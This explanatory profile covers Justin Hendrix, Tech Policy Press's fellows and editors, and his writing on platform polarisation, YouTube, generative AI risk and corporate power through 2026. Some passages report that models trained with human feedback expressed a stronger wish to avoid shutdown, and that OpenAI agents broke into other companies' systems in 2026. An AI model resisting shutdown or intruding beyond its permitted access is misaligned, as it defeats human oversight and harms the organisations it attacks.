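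Competition for fellowships has grown quickly. Tech Policy Press chose nine fellows from nearly 700 applications for 2025 and ten from more than 2,200 for 2026, according to *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). The 2027 fellowship pays $10,000 for a year of part-time work and requires at least one article a month, according to *Call for Applications* (Jahangir, 2026). A fellow who wrote only the minimum would earn about $830 an article, which makes a real difference to a freelancer, but very few of the site's writers are fellows.

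Hendrix has also used the programme to find editors. Three members of the first group became editors in January 2025, according to *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025). Ramsha Jahangir, who had reported on technology and politics in Pakistan, became a full-time associate editor and is now deputy editor. Sinha and Dean Jackson, a former investigator for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack, became part-time contributing editors.

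Two more people joined in March 2026, as Hendrix announced in *Tech Policy Press Welcomes New Assistant Editor, Tech Reporting Fellow* (2026). Ashley Faler, the assistant editor, had worked in communications for US government agencies. Her job includes making the site's work more visible. Jade-Ruyu Yan, an investigative journalist from Hong Kong, took a separate UK reporting fellowship that Tech Policy Press shares with the news site openDemocracy. The partners wanted to combine openDemocracy's reporters with Tech Policy Press's knowledge of tech policy.

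Solana Larsen, the most senior of the recent hires, became managing editor in August 2026, a title Ben Lennett had held earlier. She had edited Mozilla's Internet Health Report and spent seven years as managing editor of Global Voices, an international network that reports on online media in many languages. Hendrix announced in *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press* (2026) that she would work closely with him, Jahangir and the fellows. Several of the editors work outside the United States, although the nonprofit is a Texas corporation with a New York founder. Larsen lives in Berlin, and when Jahangir and Sinha joined the masthead, Jahangir was dividing her time between Amsterdam and Karachi and Sinha was in Delhi.

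## What has Hendrix argued about technology, democracy and AI?

Hendrix argues that a few technology companies have too much power over public life and that governments should hold them accountable for the harm they cause. He has applied this view to social media since 2017 and to AI since 2023. Over that time he has come to expect less of the companies. In the reports he co-wrote between 2021 and 2023, he asked them to reform their products and Congress to pass new laws. In 2026 he has written more about investigations and penalties.

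In 2023, Hendrix and Paul Barrett, then deputy director of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, wrote that the language models of the time did not pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They thought that regulating AI's immediate risks was the best way to prepare for larger dangers later. Hendrix doesn't seem to have revised that position since, or to have estimated how likely such a catastrophe is.

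### Social media and polarisation

Hendrix's most detailed arguments about platforms are in reports he wrote with Barrett for the NYU centre. In *Fueling the Fire*, Barrett, Hendrix and Sims (2021) asked whether social media makes Americans more politically divided. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the evidence for this was not at all clear. The team reviewed more than 50 social science studies and interviewed more than 40 people, including academics, activists and current and former industry employees.

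They looked mainly at "affective polarization", how much people dislike the other party rather than how far they disagree with it about tax or immigration. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Americans' rating fell from 48 degrees in the 1970s to 20 in 2020.

Barrett and colleagues found that using social media made existing hostility worse, but concluded that it was neither the original nor the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had begun rising decades earlier, and they also blamed the realignment of the parties, talk radio, cable television and Donald Trump's presidency. Part of their evidence was a May 2020 statement in which Facebook described three years of work on things that "can contribute to polarization". They thought the company would hardly have done this if its platform had no such effect. That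 is suggestive, but a company under public pressure might announce such a programme anyway. Most of the research they reviewed was about Facebook, so the case against Twitter and YouTube was weaker.

They made ten recommendations, five to the platforms and five to the government. They said companies should openly adjust their algorithms to reduce hostility, double the number of people who review content, and consider hiding the counts of likes and shares. They said Congress should make platforms disclose how their algorithms work and let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, write and enforce standards for the industry.

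Nieman Lab's *A new NYU report finds that Facebook is part of the polarization* (2021) praised the report's research summary but called its recommendations "a bit underwhelming". Barrett and colleagues had found that the right had moved further to the extremes than the left, yet proposed remedies for "polarization" and "divisiveness" in general. The criticism is fair, although remedies aimed at one party would have had little chance in Congress. Barrett and colleagues also recognised that hostility doesn't always mean something has gone wrong, since demands for racial equality have often provoked a backlash.

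Hendrix connected the findings to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Hendrix (2021) wrote in *How Social Media Intensifies US Polarization* that platforms had played an important role in worsening polarisation and its consequences, including political violence. The team wanted the House committee investigating the attack to use its subpoena power to find out how people had used technology to incite it. The link to violence is harder to establish than the link to hostility, because thermometer ratings measure how people feel about the other party, not what they are willing to do. Hendrix also appears to have written about the attack for Just Security, which lists 67 items under his name.

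### YouTube and access to data

Barrett and Hendrix turned next to YouTube, which researchers and politicians had studied less than Facebook or Twitter even though more Americans used it. *A Platform 'Weaponized'* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2022) draws on published research, news reports and statements from the company. The title comes from an open letter in which more than 80 fact-checking organisations complained that YouTube let people use its platform to manipulate others.

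After YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019, it recommended fewer conspiracy videos. Barrett and Hendrix accepted that the change had worked but thought it dealt with only part of the problem. People could still find extremist videos by searching or by following links from other sites, and YouTube still shared advertising revenue with popular creators who spread falsehoods. The company had also done less abroad, which accounted for more than 80% of its traffic. It ran local versions in more than 100 countries but offered fact-checking panels in only six.

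They also credited YouTube with remaining the one major outside source of news that Russians could easily reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. For years before the invasion, YouTube had helped the Kremlin's broadcaster RT build an audience in the West.

The report also describes a change in the NYU centre's position. The centre had first called for companies to regulate themselves, partly because the First Amendment limits what the US government can do about speech. When the companies' reforms fell short, it proposed a larger role for the FTC. The agency would require companies to disclose more about their business and to run "procedurally adequate" moderation, meaning they have a fair process and follow it, but it would not decide which posts stay up. This would keep the government out of most decisions about content, though perhaps not all, since an agency that finds a process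 inadequate will often have particular posts in mind.

Hendrix has argued for disclosure throughout this work, starting in 2017 with his demand that Facebook notify users who had seen Russian propaganda. *Better Access: Data for the Common Good*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report that names him as one of 20 authors, is also about disclosure. It proposes a way to give more people access to public platform data that has an unusually large effect on civic life, because of how many people see it, who posted it or how it shapes what others see. The institute doesn't separate the authors' contributions, so the report is better evidence of what Hendrix supports than of what he wrote.

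### Generative AI and existential risk

Barrett and Hendrix feared that Congress would be as slow to regulate AI as it had been to regulate social media. Congress began debating how to regulate the platforms in 2017, when they were already rich and influential, and had passed nothing by the end of 2022. *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023) describes the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or audio. They put premature release and corporate secrecy first because these made the other risks worse. The others were disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, bias, invented facts and further damage to the news business.

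They wrote that large language models "do not themselves constitute a threat" of a superintelligence that could endanger humanity. They described the models as systems that predict the next word, and cited the computer scientist Calvin Newport, who thought a superintelligent AI, if one ever came, would not be a language model. They also thought "hyperbole distracts from the task at hand". They repeated the argument in *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*, an op-ed in The Hill.

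But Barrett and Hendrix didn't dismiss the danger. They cited research in which fine-tuning a model with human feedback made it express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Models couldn't resist being turned off at the time, but the two wrote that the same impulse would be "infinitely more troubling" in a future system able to act in the physical world. They asked why anyone should trust designers to continue research that might lead to a superintelligent machine "capable of going rogue" if those designers couldn't explain how their models worked.

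The part of this view that takes comfort in a language model predicting the next word is much less reassuring now than it was in 2023. Chatbots then mostly produced text for someone to read, while companies now use language models as agents that take actions on computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had built broke into another company's systems, though this fell far short of a threat to humanity.

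Their policy argument has held up better. Some of their nine recommendations would help against both kinds of danger. They wanted companies to test models in the laboratory until the companies had proved them safe, and to work more on interpretability, the study of why models behave as they do. A new federal agency for digital industries, one option they suggested, could also deal with later risks. But labels on AI-generated content and a privacy law would do little to stop an agent that had escaped its developers' control, so regulating present harms would only partly prepare for later ones.

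Barrett and Hendrix were also wary of AI executives who asked for regulation. Their companies planned to keep releasing products in the meantime, and Meta had spent years publicly endorsing rules for social media while its lobbyists opposed specific bills. They accepted that the AI companies might be sincere, but warned that the companies' support could waver once there were detailed proposals to vote on.

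### Corporate power in 2026

By 2026 Hendrix was writing and speaking about technology companies more as a political force. In May he interviewed Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official who helped create the EU's main privacy law, for *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (Hendrix, 2026). Nemitz hoped the United States would regulate its own technology firms. Hendrix wondered whether Americans could do so, or now saw those firms as "vehicles for empire".

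Hendrix's questions as an interviewer may not show what he believes, but he also made statements of his own. He referred to an "authoritarian slide" in the United States. He also saw a "fundamental anxiety" among AI's creators, who were telling the public both that the technology would make the future unknowable and that it was the way to control that future.

Hendrix also co-writes a monthly summary of US policy with his assistant editor Ashley Faler and two consultants who work with foundations and nonprofits. In *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they described the White House approach to advanced AI as a voluntary programme of "self-policing". That sounds more sceptical than the 2023 report, in which Barrett and Hendrix said the place to begin was more vigorous self-regulation. But the roundup has four authors, so it is weak evidence that Hendrix's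 own thinking has changed.

Hendrix's views are clearer in his newsletter, and his Tech Policy Press biography describes the opinions as his own. In *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, written after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Hendrix (2026) called the coming months a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for progress on technology and democracy. He expected an important wave of investigations into harms from government overreach and "corporate greed and irresponsibility". He also thought it important to offer a positive vision of what technology could do for people.

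Hendrix cited an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In December he and his co-authors wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The poll is good evidence that voters want Congress to pay attention to AI, but it doesn't reliably show what they want Congress to do. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre may have no opinion on how companies should test their models. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what form any action will take.

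Hendrix bluntly criticised the technology industry's attitude to the law on 6 December. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told a Senate committee that it took his company "a couple of years" to realise that its goal was to comply fully with the law, including export controls. In *Jensen Huang Says Quiet Part Out Loud*, Hendrix (2026) found this hardly surprising, writing that Silicon Valley chief executives tend to behave "as if laws matter only if you get caught, and not much even then."

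He gave two other examples. When Elon Musk's AI system Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, Musk at one point said critics were looking for an "excuse for censorship". Reuters had also reported on internal documents in which Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, and put its revenue from the legally riskiest of them at as much as $3.5 billion every six months. Meta disputed the assertion in the documents that it should act only if forced.

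Meta is the best of these examples because it shows why a company might break the law even if no one there is especially reckless. If the fine is smaller than the revenue, paying it is a cost of doing business, and the remedy would be larger fines or another kind of penalty. The Musk example is weaker, since a contemptuous reply to critics doesn't show that Musk expected to escape the law. Three companies are also too few to establish an industry-wide habit. Hendrix said only that real consequences for Nvidia "could" begin an era of "true accountability", and he pointed out that President Trump had assured the company's board that Huang was "absolutely fine".

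### Slowing down AI development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Hendrix covered it the next day in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026).

He began with that week's news. Iran had reportedly used Anthropic's AI to target US Navy ships, Yemen's Houthi movement had tried to use it to build ballistic missiles, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out another cyberattack. He wrote that this appeared "to many" to be a crisis, but stated as fact that the destabilising effects of releasing these products "without constraints" were becoming apparent.

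He was warier of predictions. He wrote that talk of "doomsday" (his quotation marks) was perhaps most pronounced inside the AI companies, where executives and developers were "expressing their vivid imaginations about what might happen next". The phrase is gently mocking and suggests that he sees their extinction scenarios as speculation. But he didn't call them false, and he then described Amodei's proposals without arguing against them.

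The cyberattack doesn't fit this contrast between real effects and imagined ones. It was a small example of people losing control of AI, which the executives feared on a much larger scale. It also may not have involved a released product. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which Hendrix also co-wrote, says that the breaches companies disclosed that month happened during testing. Rules about releasing products would not have prevented those breaches. That would take rules about what companies do with models before release, which is closer to what Amodei had in mind.

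Amodei proposed that outside evaluators get continuing access to AI companies, much like employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also proposed that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and that they try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, even though compliance would be hard to check.

Hendrix then quoted a long reply from David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump. Sacks supported slowing down but said the companies could do so without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel and said the evaluator METR was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He also said the companies were protecting themselves from lawsuits. Hendrix neither endorsed nor disputed these claims.

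He also didn't answer the question in his title. He probably doubts that the companies should set the pace, given what he has written about self-regulation, but he didn't say who should. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, which Tech Policy Press published three days later, Barrett (2026) went further and told readers to treat the executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection. Hendrix made no such accusation in his newsletter, although he and Barrett wrote the 2023 report together.

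People who are most concerned about losing control of AI worry about mistakes that nobody can undo. Voters can remove a government and courts can break up a monopoly, but there may be no way to recover from an AI system that people can no longer stop. Hendrix reported a version of this warning in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026), where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". If Altman is right, making companies accountable is not enough, because a company that obeys every law could still build an AI system it can't control.

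Hendrix's concern with power covers a different danger from loss of control, because an AI system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still give a few companies, or one government, enormous power over everyone else. His concern is also relevant to whether a slowdown would last, since a company that sets its own limit can later remove it. Which danger deserves more attention depends largely on how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen, and Hendrix has written little about either question.

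Hendrix and Amodei agree more about what should be done about AI than about its dangers. In 2023 Barrett and Hendrix wrote that in an ideal world AI companies would slow down and keep new products in the laboratory until they were safe. They also wanted developers to try to understand their models "rather than building ever-more-powerful LLMs". Three years later, Amodei asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. Both Hendrix and Amodei also want governments to set standards.

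Back then, Barrett and Hendrix had used Amodei as an example of the industry's "unsettling detachment" from the consequences of its work. They quoted him telling a conference that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.
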